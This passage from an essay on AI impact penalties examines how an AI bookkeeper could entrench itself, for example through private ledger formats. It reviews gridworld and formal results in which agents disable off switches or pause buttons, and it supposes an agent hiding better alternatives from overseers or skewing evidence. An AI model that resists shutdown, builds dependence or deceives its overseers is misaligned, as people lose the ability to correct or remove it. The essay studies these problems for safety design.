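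Many rewards fall in between. If the agent's reward rises by 0.3 for each 1 that people gain, the full-cost penalty starts to discourage good service at a weight of 0.3 instead of 1. Lindner and colleagues observe that designers can't assign a reward to every consequence of a task, so most get none, often including the ones that made the task worth doing. The AI bookkeeper that slows down to make itself easier to remove is therefore a realistic worry, even though a perfectly specified reward and a light penalty would prevent the slowdown.

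### Skills that people are right to drop

Some after-removal loss is worth accepting, because keeping up skills that an AI has replaced can take more effort than the skills are worth. Writing, arithmetic and computers all changed which mental skills people kept up, and *AI as Part of Self* (2026) argues that the danger comes from unstructured delegation to AI rather than from losing skills as such. *Brainrot* (2026), which is mostly about the harms of AI, accepts that calculators make adults who already know arithmetic more productive with little or no damage to their abilities.

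Suppose the firm in the bookkeeping example takes design A but pays to keep its clerks in full practice. Their wages lower V_on from 160 to 130, and their retained skills raise V_off from 90 to 100. The firm is 30 worse off while the AI runs and 10 better off if it is removed, so keeping the clerks in practice is worthwhile only if the chance of removal is above 75 per cent. Choosing A over B is worthwhile if that chance is above about 11 per cent. Both changes reduce after-removal loss, but only the second seems sensible for a firm that expects to keep its AI.

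A penalty on after-removal loss doesn't account for this difference, and with a high enough weight it can again discourage useful work. If D isn't available, A's score falls to 100 at a weight of 6, and at any higher weight doing nothing is best. The agent would then give up a benefit of 60 to avoid a loss of 10 that it may have had no sensible way to prevent.

The firm's calculation can still miss some losses. Skill is useful for noticing that an AI has gone wrong as well as for replacing it, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need solid knowledge of a field to take over when automation fails. Each firm may also dismiss its clerks because it assumes it could hire an outside bookkeeper in an emergency. That is reasonable for one firm, but if every firm does it, there may be no outside bookkeepers left. An OECD review cited in *A minimal dynamical model of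 human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes several studies in which people performed no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost access to an AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a similar effect. Such findings can show that a loss occurred, but they don't show whether it was worth preventing.

### How much of the loss was avoidable

Entrenchment can be measured as the amount by which a design's after-removal loss exceeds the smallest such loss among designs that provide about the same benefit. B has an after-removal loss of 50, while A provides nearly the same benefit with a loss of 10. Roughly 40 of B's loss was therefore avoidable and counts as entrenchment, while the remaining 10 counts as useful dependence.

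If the designer penalises only avoidable loss, again at a weight of 2, A scores 160, D 150, C 100 and B 85. A now ranks first, and because none of its loss counts as avoidable, increasing the weight will never make doing nothing score higher than A.

The word "about" matters because without it a supplier could excuse any amount of entrenchment with a tiny improvement in service. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action would give at least as much welfare with less harm. B would pass a test modelled on this one, because no other design matches its 165. Their medical example shows why some tolerance is sensible. Using a model fitted to trials of the drug aripiprazole, they find that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduces expected harm by 90 per cent and the treatment's effect by only 2 per cent. Similarly, moving from B to A removes 80 per cent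 of the after-removal loss and gives up about 8 per cent of the benefit.

Too much tolerance causes the opposite problem. If the designer treats 150 as about the same as 165, D becomes the comparison and all of B's loss counts as avoidable. If the designer also treats 150 as about the same as 160, all of A's loss counts as avoidable too. The designer can't calculate the right tolerance from these numbers and has to decide how much benefit people should give up to keep their alternatives open.

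The minimum is also hard to know because it depends on designs that may not exist yet. The best design found so far gives only an upper limit on it. If someone later invents a bookkeeper as good as A with an after-removal loss of 3, B's avoidable loss rises to 47 although B hasn't changed. Blaming B's developers for not using a method that didn't exist would be unfair, so the test should probably include only alternatives they could have known about. But a very capable agent may know more about the alternatives than its overseers do. If its penalty depends on the best alternative the overseers know about, it has a reason not to tell them about a better one.

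Testing the alternatives takes time too. Skills fade over years, so a one-month trial would provide little evidence of how skilled A's clerks will be in year five. The results will also vary between firms, since only some may have staff who keep a manual up to date.

A more basic limitation is that even unavoidable losses can make people afraid to use the off switch. Someone deciding whether to remove A faces the full shutdown cost of 70, however it is divided. Heitzig and Potham analyse a toy model of a robot designed to preserve people's power to achieve their goals. It will usually leave them a working pause button, but it may disable the button if they can do far more with its help than without it. Excellent service and lost skill both widen this gap between what people can do with help and without it. A penalty on avoidable loss prevents needless additions to the gap but allows the rest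 for the sake of a useful service, which may be too lenient for a system that could do serious harm.

### The world that never had the AI

Nobody can observe V_never. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) distinguish asking what will happen if an agent stops acting now from asking what would have happened if it had never acted. A firm can partly answer the first question by switching its AI off for a week, but the second is about a history that didn't take place. Lindner and colleagues add that an AI that does nothing isn't quite the same as one that was never there, because its presence alone can change things. For example, a firm might sack its clerks on the day it installs an AI, before the AI has done any work. Published impact penalties mostly use comparisons that are easier to compute.

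Early on, the firm's recent records give a fair estimate of V_never, and similar firms without an AI can help for a while longer. After that, the estimate depends increasingly on guesses about what people would have done instead. Economic historians face the same problem with American railroads. Donaldson and Hornbeck (2013), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, estimate that removing every railroad in 1890 would have reduced the value of farmland by 63.5 per cent, an annual loss of 3.4 per cent of national output. This is roughly a shutdown cost, because it takes the country as it was in 1890, with the canals it had then, whereas a country that had never had railroads would have built more canals.

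In 1964, the economist Robert Fogel tried to work out which extra canals would have been built without the railroads. He estimated that they would have made up for 30 per cent of the loss on trade between farms and their nearest main markets. Donaldson and Hornbeck find that the same canals would have made up for only 13 per cent of the total loss from removing the railroads. The two percentages are shares of different losses. Better maps don't explain the gap, because a version of Fogel's approach with modern mapping software gives 31 per cent. On the 13 per cent figure, the lack of these canals accounts for an after-removal loss of a little over 0.4 per cent of national output, before subtracting the cost of digging them.

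Without railroads, people might also have built better country roads, which would have made up for about 20 per cent of the loss. But most of the benefit of better roads would have been available with railroads too, so it is doubtful that railroads prevented them. Similarly, an estimate of after-removal loss can go wrong by assuming that the AI displaced every alternative that doesn't exist. Fogel also had to assume how prices and productivity in water transport would have developed without competition from railroads, and the Minneapolis Fed's *railroad redux* describes a critique of that assumption by the economist Thomas Holmes. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that higher shipping rates on the waterways could have made the losses 22 per cent worse. Swisher (2017), in *Reassessing Railroads and Growth*, tries to deal with canals more thoroughly by modelling which ones people would have built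 between 1830 and 1861 without railroad technology.

The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale with a firm's AI bookkeeper. Suppose that after five years, the firm would have bought other software and reached 130 instead of 100 if it had never adopted design A. A's service benefit is now 30 and its after-removal loss is 40, although its shutdown cost is still 70 and the AI is doing what it did before. If the firm could buy the same software after removing A, V_off would also rise and much of the loss would disappear. Whether it could do so quickly is again a matter of judgement.

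An agent might also influence the estimate of V_never. An AI that has kept a firm's books for ten years holds most of the evidence about how the firm would have managed without it. If its penalty counts only positive after-removal loss, it can reduce the penalty by making the firm seem worse off in that case. With V_never estimated at 50 instead of 100, B would appear to cause no loss.

The avoidable-loss test is less exposed to this problem, because it compares two designs with each other. B's loss exceeds A's by

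(V_never − 50) − (V_never − 90) = 40,

and V_never cancels. If the firm would have reached 130 without any AI, A's loss is 40 and B's is 80, but the difference is still 40. The cancellation works as long as both designs leave people worse off than if they had never had the AI. If V_never were only 80, A would cause no loss and B would cause 30, all of it avoidable. A designer who can't say much about the past can therefore still say that B is more entrenched than it needed to be, provided that somebody has built A or can show convincingly that it would work.

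## Simulated agents: what existing impact penalties count

Researchers have tested most impact penalties in gridworlds, small simulated rooms where an agent moves from square to square. Their designers had damage such as broken vases in mind, rather than people coming to rely on a service. But every penalty compares two worlds, and the choice of worlds determines whether the penalty counts good service, entrenchment or both as impact.

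### A world where the AI was never switched on

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) describe a general penalty meant to be safe even for a very powerful AI. They cap the task reward but not the impact penalty, so no success at the task can make up for an enormous impact.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" measures impact against a world in which the AI was never switched on. It defines that world with a thought experiment in which the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI compares the futures it expects if the signal got through with those it expects if the gas blocked it. Because any action rearranges atoms, one version of the penalty describes the world by millions or billions of coarser facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange.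 The impact is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of these facts.

This is close to comparing V_on with V_never, but it also counts changes for the better, so it penalises the service benefit. Armstrong and Levinstein know this is a problem and want a low negative impact, but they don't think anyone can list the negative impacts in advance. They also doubt that lowering the weight until the AI does something useful would be safe. The mere news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy and later AI research. If so, any weight that let the AI act would also let it have a large impact.

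One way to keep an impact penalty from counting a wanted effect bears directly on useful dependence. Suppose an AI gives stock market advice, and its owners will announce in a year that the advice was good if they have become ten times richer. The AI compares two worlds in which they make this announcement, one where its advice made them rich and one where it stayed off and a random message happened to make them rich. The owners get rich in both worlds, so the penalty doesn't count their gains, only whatever else the AI changed.

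For an AI bookkeeper, the equivalent would be to compare a firm whose AI closes the books in a day with a firm whose books are closed in a day by some other means. The clerks might be out of practice in both worlds, in which case their loss of skill would cancel out, but unreadable ledgers would appear only in the world with the AI. This comparison is nearly the test for avoidable loss, which compares designs that provide about the same benefit, and it becomes unreliable in the same circumstances. Armstrong and Levinstein want the good result to be reasonably likely without the AI, because otherwise the comparison world would be a strange one. If nobody else can provide the service, there is no ordinary world to compare with.

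### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested penalties simple enough to compute in a gridworld. Their agents learned by trial and error using tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each move in each situation. Each agent had 10,000 attempts, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds. The researchers scored the agents on a hidden measure, where 1 meant the behaviour they wanted and 0 meant the behaviour they feared. They also used this measure to pick the best weight for each penalty in each room, which a designer couldn't do for a side effect nobody had foreseen.

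The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, or the room as the agent found it, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause. In the sushi room, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Nobody can restore the starting state once the person has eaten, so agents with two of the three types of penalty took the dish off the belt. An AI bookkeeper with this baseline might try to stop the firm from buying new software, which would lead directly to entrenchment.

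The *inaction* baseline is the room as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Agents with this baseline left the sushi alone but often undid their own work. In the vase room, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase is broken in the baseline, so under most of the penalties the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A bookkeeping agent with the same incentive might chase an overdue invoice, collect its reward when the invoice is paid, and then arrange a refund.

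*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adopted in a later version of their paper. At each step, it compares the outcome of the agent's action with the outcome of doing nothing at that step. The agent receives the penalty for saving the vase only once, together with the reward, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back. Every penalty with this baseline performed well in both rooms.

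### How the penalties measure a change

Besides a baseline, which determines the worlds to compare, the penalty needs a measure of how far apart those worlds are. Krakovna and colleagues base their measure on what the agent could still bring about. They define R(x; y), the reachability of state y from state x, as the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y by the best route and γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a state 10 steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0.

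The obvious penalty, 1 − R(current state; baseline state), measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. It is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred, since the agent can't get back in either case. In the box room, the agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box sideways or take a shorter path that jams the box in a corner. Neither push is strictly reversible, so the penalty is at its maximum for both, and the agents took the shorter path.

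*Relative reachability* deals with this by considering every state the agent might want to reach, including those it has no current reason to visit. If c is the current state and b is the baseline state, the penalty is the

average over all states s of max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0).

The "max" truncates the penalty, so states that have become easier to reach don't count. A box in the corner puts many more arrangements of the room out of reach than a box to one side, so agents with this penalty took the longer path and pushed the box sideways.

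*Attainable utility preservation*, the method that Turner and colleagues propose, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, each of which stands for something the agent might have been told to do instead. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent can expect under goal i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues goal i as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. The penalty is the

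sum over all goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|.

Because of the absolute value bars, gains and losses in ability both count. Turner and colleagues divide the penalty by the sum of the no-op values, so that its size doesn't depend on the units of the goals, then multiply it by a weight λ and subtract the result from the task reward. This can discourage the agent from finishing its task. In most of their rooms, reaching the target earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any other goal. The scaled penalty is then 1, the net reward is 1 − λ, and an agent with λ above 1 never finishes.

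Krakovna and another group of colleagues proposed the *future-tasks* approach in 2020. It gives the agent extra reward for leaving the world in a state where it could still carry out other tasks. In Naiff and Goel's version, each task is to reach some state, and the credit for it is γ raised to the number of steps the agent would need now or the number it would need in the baseline, whichever is larger. If a task takes 5 steps in the baseline, an agent that can now do it in 2 gets no extra credit, but one that now needs 8 loses some. Relative reachability also gives no credit for gains, and Naiff and Goel describe the two methods as equivalent when each action has only one possible outcome.

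The 2020 proposal generally allows the agent to undo its effects, but discourages it from undoing the task itself by continuing to reward it after the task is finished. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to prevent its own shutdown. They also note that many tasks have no finishing point, and keeping a firm's books is one of them.

### Switching the agent off in both futures

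A comparison that looks only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. To catch such effects, researchers add *rollouts*, which simulate what happens if the agent does nothing further. They then compare "act, then stop" with "do nothing, then stop".

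This helps separate service from entrenchment because the agent is off in both futures. If an AI bookkeeper reconciles tonight's bank statements, neither future includes tomorrow's reconciliation, so the penalty doesn't count the value of its continuing service. If it converts the ledgers to a private format tonight, only one future contains unreadable ledgers, and the penalty can count them.

If the designer measured how well people could expect to do, these comparisons would add up to the after-removal loss. Suppose Design B, the bookkeeper with the private format, has run for five years. Removing it today would leave the firm at 50, against 100 if the firm had never had it. If it had stopped after one, two, three or four years, the firm would now be at 98, 94, 86 or 72, because an earlier stop would have given the firm longer to recover. Comparing "work for a year, then stop" with "do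 nothing, then stop" gives a loss of 2 for the first year, and the later years add 4, 8, 14 and 22. The figures for the years in between always cancel, so the total is the difference between the first and last figures, 100 and 50. That total of 50 is B's entire after-removal loss and doesn't include its service benefit of 65.

For this to work, gains have to offset losses. Suppose an AI spends its first year sorting out muddled records, which would leave the firm at 120 if the AI then stopped, and afterwards lets them deteriorate until the figure is 90. The net loss is 10, but a penalty truncated every year would count the whole fall of 30. Lindner and colleagues give an everyday example. A robot opens the front door to go shopping, and if it stopped there, the wind would blow in and knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty penalizes the robot for the vase when it opens the door, and doesn't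 reduce the penalty when it closes the door. An AI bookkeeper would likewise get no credit for converting its ledgers back to a standard format before it left.

### Whose abilities count

The published penalties differ from this ideal in a more important way, because they measure what the agent can do. Krakovna and colleagues calculate the value of a rollout as

(1 − γ)(V_0 + γV_1 + γ²V_2 + …),

where V_k is how well the agent could do at some goal if it came back to life after k idle steps. The agent is therefore off during the rollout, but the penalty keeps asking what it could achieve if it were on. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, again using the agent's own prospects.

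This hardly matters for a robot alone in a room with a vase, because a broken vase is broken for everyone, but it matters a great deal for dependence. The AI can read the ledgers that the firm's staff cannot, and it could convert them back to standard ones at any time. Relative reachability would therefore register little or no loss, even though the staff could never produce standard ledgers without the AI.

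The penalty can also make the opposite error. Suppose the AI trains a clerk to run the payroll and then gives up its own access to the payroll system. The firm now depends less on the AI, but the AI can reach fewer states, so the penalty counts a sensible handover as damage.

Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical, meaning that they refer to the abilities of one particular agent. They point out that a sufficiently powerful agent can change the world a great deal and still be able to achieve whatever it might want, so its own abilities are a poor measure of its effect on everyone else. An agent can also evade a penalty on gains in ability by building a second agent outside its control, whose abilities don't count as its own.

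### The off switch

Measuring the agent's abilities also creates a problem when the agent expects somebody to switch it off. Turner and colleagues designed a room where the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal, unless it first disables an off switch. Krakovna and colleagues tested their own agents in this room. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted all changes.

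The agent can do nothing once it is off, so its abilities fall to zero in the baseline. An agent that disables the switch keeps its abilities, and a truncated penalty ignores this because it is a gain. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline in this room, but Turner and colleagues did. Their agents planned ahead with a perfect model of each room, and a pass means that the agent behaved in the best way available.

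| Penalty | Doesn't jam a crate in a corner | Doesn't bump into a person | Leaves the off switch alone | Doesn't put the vase back | Doesn't block a passing pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, all changes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
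| Attainable utility, inaction baseline, all changes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline, all changes | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

These results depend on the details of the agent and the test. With the starting-state baseline, Turner and colleagues' agents disabled the switch, but Krakovna and colleagues' agents left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues also say that their result for the inaction baseline doesn't hold in a different test, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

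The rollouts are essential. A simpler version of attainable utility preservation, which compares the action with a single no-op, also failed the off-switch test. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch at the next, so disabling it now seems to gain very little. In a worked example, Turner and colleagues find a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 with the γ of 0.996 they used in their experiments.

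A truncated penalty on after-removal loss would also have a gap here, though for a different reason. V_off assumes that removal succeeds. If an AI disables its off switch and then sits idle, people are no worse off in the rollout than if it had left the switch alone. The penalty would discourage the AI from making its removal harmful but not from preventing it, so the designer would have to protect the switch separately.

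### How much help a penalty can suppress

Counting all changes protects the switch, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that it can hinder desirable change more than counting losses does. A penalty can greatly reduce how much an agent helps. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses gridworlds based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The agent is rewarded for reaching a goal, and it can free a person trapped in a vat only by smashing the vat. The paper then adds a side-effect penalty, which the agent calculates from values it learned under random rewards.

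In one room, an agent with no penalty freed the person in 98.7 per cent of episodes because the occupied vat stood on its shortest route. With the penalty, the figure fell to 0.3 per cent. It rose to 99.8 per cent when the researchers added a term that rewarded helping by making the agent take into account how it would fare in the trapped person's place. Across all four rooms with a trapped person, the agent rescued the person in at most 0.3 per cent of episodes with the penalty alone, and in at least 99.5 per cent with both terms.

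The experiments from 2018 and 2019 are now mainly of historical interest as tests of what agents can do. They used tiny rooms and perfect simulators, and Krakovna and colleagues say that exact relative reachability is impractical for anything larger because it compares every pair of states. Much current work concerns language-model agents, which act by writing text and operating software. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that research on whether such agents' actions are reversible has mostly evaluated agents rather than trained them. For example, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It found an unauthorised side effect, such as a message to the wrong person, in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of runs that achieved the user's goal. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable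 Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language models by replacing the agent's abilities with overseers' scores for each proposed action.

A test can catch a misdirected email within a single task, but dependence takes months or years to develop. To detect dependence, a test would have to let simulated users lose skills or discard alternatives and then take the agent away.

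### When doing nothing already leads to disaster

The stepwise baseline treats doing nothing as harmless even when it isn't. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent is driving along a winding road where a no-op at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent could spill coffee all over the car without a penalty, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. Lindner and colleagues add that moving the baseline back to the start may not help, because the agent may have taken over from a human driver when the car was already moving.

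People who can't do without an AI are in much the same position. Suppose a firm would collapse within a month if its AI bookkeeper stopped tonight, and the AI now destroys the last printed copies of the customer accounts. The firm collapses in both futures, so the penalty is zero. But with six months' notice, the firm could have used those copies to rebuild its ledgers and survive. If the penalty was in force when the AI took the earlier steps that made the firm so dependent, it would have counted them. If an earlier system or the managers' own decisions created the dependence, the penalty never counts it against this AI.

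A proof in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) relies on a similar assumption. It uses a running measure of how far people have lost control of an AI, and a no-op adds nothing to this measure, "since nothing changes". This is reasonable for a robot waiting for instructions but less so for an AI that runs a payment system, because the threat of doing nothing may give that AI leverage over its operators.

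A better baseline would be a careful withdrawal. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that the driving agent's default could be to follow the road, although they say such defaults are hard to define without referring to the task. An AI bookkeeper's default might be to finish the month's accounts, export the ledgers in a standard format and help a replacement get started. Comparing "destroy the copies, then withdraw carefully" with "withdraw carefully" is more likely to reveal the damage, because the firm might fail after an orderly exit only if the copies were gone.

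However, this baseline relies on the AI's cooperation. It misses the private format because the AI translates everything before leaving, but the format would still trap the firm if a malfunction forced it to remove the AI. A designer would therefore probably want to run both comparisons and penalise the larger loss, because the abrupt stop reveals what only the AI can undo and the careful withdrawal reveals damage to the firm's chances of an orderly exit.

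No-op rollouts can also make good work look harmful. Lindner and colleagues point out that a jumping agent can't plan its landing if the rollout assumes it does nothing after take-off. Similarly, an AI converting a firm's ledgers to a better format would leave them half converted if it stopped after the first night, so the penalty discourages it from starting. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the rollout could let the agent carry on with its current plan. That would make the penalty worse at handling dependence, because one future would contain a working AI and the other an idle one, and a penalty on all changes would again count the continuing service, just as shutdown cost does. It would be better to let the AI finish the conversion and then stop.

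### Whether a penalty can do without human values

Lindner and colleagues doubt that an impact penalty can spare the designer from specifying what people care about. In their example, an AI runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the total mass of waste. If one reaction could produce a small amount of toxic waste and another a larger amount of harmless gas, the penalty favours the toxic one. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't help, because a high weight closes the plant and a lower one risks a toxic release. To fix this, the designer has to tell the AI that toxic waste is worse than harmless gas, which requires specifying what people care about.

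Naiff and Goel make the same point with an example from Stuart Armstrong. An AI might calculate that its actions will slightly disturb the Earth's motion and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced.

Turner and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a designer may not need to know which goals matter, because serious damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Spilled paint, for example, interferes with any goal that involves a clean floor. An agent that stays able to achieve a wide range of goals will therefore often still be able to achieve the one its designers should have given it. Their experiments used random auxiliary goals, which contained no information about what the designers wanted. The default was 30 goals, but five were enough to prevent side effects.

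This is good evidence that a penalty can be neutral, safe and useful in a small room with a few objects. It doesn't deal with the chemical plant, since poison in a river may not interfere with anything the AI could do. The same is true of lost skills and discarded alternatives, because they mainly restrict people.

A penalty on entrenchment will need some judgement about what matters, for instance that the clerks' ability to close the books is worth more than their memory of an old program's menus. Naiff and Goel think it may be easier to agree on what counts as a large impact than on what is good. They say Gandhi and Hitler would both have considered the invasion of Poland impactful. They suggest that a cautious designer could count an act as impactful if it is impactful to any human.

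Managers, clerks and auditors could probably agree in this way that unreadable ledgers are a serious matter. But they would also agree that closing the books in a day instead of two weeks is a big change, so this rule would penalise the service along with the entrenchment. To separate the two, the designer has to measure what people could still do if the AI were gone.

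## Formal models that give weight to what people can do without the AI

Most penalties tested in gridworlds measure what the agent can do. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose measuring what people can do, and their 2026 paper revises the proposal. Their agent has no task of its own. It acts to increase human power, meaning people's ability to achieve many different goals, without trying to guess which goals they actually have.

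### Counting the goals people can reach

A goal in this scheme is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which a shop has filed its tax return. Let C_g be a person's ability to reach goal g. It is 1 if the world is already in one of those states. Otherwise it is the probability that the person will get there, reduced a little for each step it takes. The person's power is

I = log₂(sum over all goals g of C_g^ζ).

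The exponent ζ is above 1 so that a reliable ability counts for more than several unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. The logarithm turns the sum into bits. Someone who can bring about any of eight outcomes with certainty has 3 bits of power, and someone who can do this for only two outcomes has 1 bit. Someone with only an even chance of bringing about each of four outcomes has 0 bits, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero.

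The 2026 paper combines people's power with

P = −log₂(sum over all people h of 2^(−ξI_h)),

where ξ is positive and sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. A very powerful person adds almost nothing to the sum, so giving them still more barely changes P. Suppose ξ is 1 and two people have 1 bit each, which is one either-or choice apiece. If the AI takes away one person's choice, no increase in the other's power can make up for it. A firm's owner may gain from an AI bookkeeper while its clerks lose the skills they live by, and under this formula the owner's gain can't easily cancel the clerks' loss. Two further formulas combine power over time and across uncertain outcomes, again giving extra weight to the cases where people can do little.

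Every goal counts equally, so the result depends on how the designer lists the goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, which can distort the measure. A list with forty kinds of sales report and one entry for paying the staff would give very little weight to the ability to pay the staff.

A more serious problem for detecting dependence is that C_g includes the AI's help. A person who can get anything done by asking the AI, but nothing without it, counts as powerful as long as the AI is running.

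The one experiment in the 2025 paper doesn't test this. A robot and a person share a small gridworld with a locked door that the person can't open. The robot isn't told where the person wants to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This is some evidence that the objective can produce useful behaviour without a task reward. But the person can still use the unlocked door if the robot then breaks down, whereas bookkeeping has to be done again every month.

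Heitzig and Potham also analyse, but don't simulate, an example closer to the unreadable ledgers. A robot opens a series of boxes containing switches, each of which controls some aspect of the world. In every box, fewer than half the switches have labels that a person can read. The robot gives those to the person, because they add to the person's power. It keeps the others, because the person couldn't use them and handing them over would delay the next box. If each box held five switches, two of them readable, after ten boxes the person would have 20 and the robot 30. The robot can't relabel switches in this example. Even if it could, it would probably leave the labels as they were if relabelling a switch took longer than finding a readable one in the next box.

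### The pause button and the destroy button

Both papers also consider whether such an AI would let people switch it off. The AI helps one person and can enable or disable two buttons. One pauses it until the person presses again, and the other destroys it. The person can reach y goals with the AI active and x goals without it, so the gap is d = y − x. The AI assumes that the person will pause it with probability p whenever possible, and it discounts the future by a factor γ at each step. (The 2026 paper gives x and y in bits, but its formulas fit numbers of goals, which is how the 2025 version defines them.)

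If the AI disables both buttons, the person has y goals from then on. If it leaves the pause button working, the person gains one more, because pausing the AI is itself something they might want to do. They then have y + 1 goals while the AI is active and x + 1 while it is on pause, and the pauses carry a share pγ of the total weight. When x and y are large compared with the gap, the value of leaving the button on is close to the average

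(1 − pγ)(y + 1) + pγ(x + 1) = y + 1 − pγd.

This is better than y when pγd is below 1, so the AI leaves the button on if one extra goal is worth more than the help it expects the person to lose.

The AI disables both buttons when p is above a certain limit. With y = 100, x = 90 and γ = 0.99, that limit is about 10 per cent under the approximation. The full formula gives more weight to periods when the person can do less, and in the 2026 simulation the limit is near 1/11 when the chance of destruction isn't negligible.

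The AI rarely leaves the destroy button on, because destruction would end its help for good. Under the approximation, if p is 1 per cent, the AI leaves this button on only when the chance of destruction at each step is below about 0.09 per cent. The 2025 paper gives a similar result. With a 0.1 per cent chance of destruction, the AI would leave the button on only if the person could reach at least about 92 of the 100 goals unaided.

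Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether this behaviour is undesirable, since the AI refuses only when refusing increases human power as the formula measures it. But the AI's calculation could be wrong, and they warn that training might produce a "convenient" but inaccurate model of the world. The example also leaves out the main reason for having an off switch, which is that the person may know the AI's plan is bad. The robot in the Off-Switch Game waits for this reason. In Heitzig and Potham's example, the person presses the buttons at fixed rates that don't depend on how well the AI is behaving, and a working pause button counts as one more goal among a hundred.

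### Two ways to widen the gap

Suppose the AI improves its service, so that y rises from 100 to 110 while x stays at 90. Now suppose instead that it adopts a private file format, so that y stays at 100 while x falls from 90 to 80. In both cases the gap becomes 20, and the approximate limit on p falls to about 5 per cent. With the exponent from the 2025 paper's numerical example, the full formula gives nearly equal limits of 4.2 per cent for the better service and 4.1 per cent for the private format. An AI that expected a 6 per cent chance of a pause would leave the button on before either change and disable it after either one.

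The AI favors raising y over lowering x. Raising y increases human power, while lowering x reduces it as long as the pause button works, because the AI expects to spend part of its time on pause. But once the AI has disabled both buttons, the person's power depends only on y, and the AI has no reason to keep x from falling. If x does fall, the gap widens and the AI has even less reason to turn the buttons back on. Excellent service could therefore lead to entrenchment, even if it had caused no after-removal loss before the buttons were disabled.

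The 2026 paper also describes a version in which the AI has some other task and may take only actions that keep long-term human power at or above its current level. This version is closer to an impact penalty, but it has the same weakness. A change that raised y by 10 and lowered x by 10 would pass if the AI expected to stay on.

### Planning for its own failure

Heitzig and Potham suggest a remedy in an appendix to the 2026 paper. The designer adds to the AI's model of the world a chance δ at every step that the AI will stop working, temporarily or for good. They expect this to discourage the AI from making people depend on it too much, but they have not proved or tested this.

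If the failure is permanent, the share of the discounted future that comes after it is

w = γδ/(1 − γ + γδ).

If x and y are steady levels, the AI now maximises roughly (1 − w)y + wx, which gives weight to x without penalising better service. A light penalty on shutdown cost gives the same score, so the AI would rank the four bookkeeping designs the same way under either. The table treats each step as a month and sets γ to 0.99.

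| Assumed chance of failure each month | Weight on the time after failure | Best design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | B: private format |
| 0.1 per cent | 9 per cent | B: private format |
| 0.2 per cent | 17 per cent | A: standard format |
| 1 per cent | 50 per cent | D: teaches its users |

The actual power objective would probably favour the fallback somewhat more, because it gives extra weight to periods when people can do little.

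Heitzig and Potham recommend a rate above 1 − γ, which is 1 per cent in this example. That is a strong setting because it puts about half the weight or more on the time after failure. If nobody can build D, the rate also has an upper limit of about 6 per cent a month, above which the AI would do best to offer no service at all.

It is hard to say what monthly rate a designer should assume. At 1 per cent, the AI's expected life is a little over eight years, which seems reasonable for a software product. But a firm's honest estimate might be 0.1 per cent, which implies an expected life of more than 80 years, and the AI would then choose the private format. The designer has good reason to set the rate above any forecast, because the off switch is most valuable when the AI has a fault that nobody predicted. Setting the rate then means choosing how much service to give up for a better fallback,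 as does setting the weight on a penalty. A firm's managers can at least discuss a chance of losing the service more easily than an abstract weight. However, the rate doesn't distinguish losses that the AI could have avoided from skills that the clerks were right to drop.

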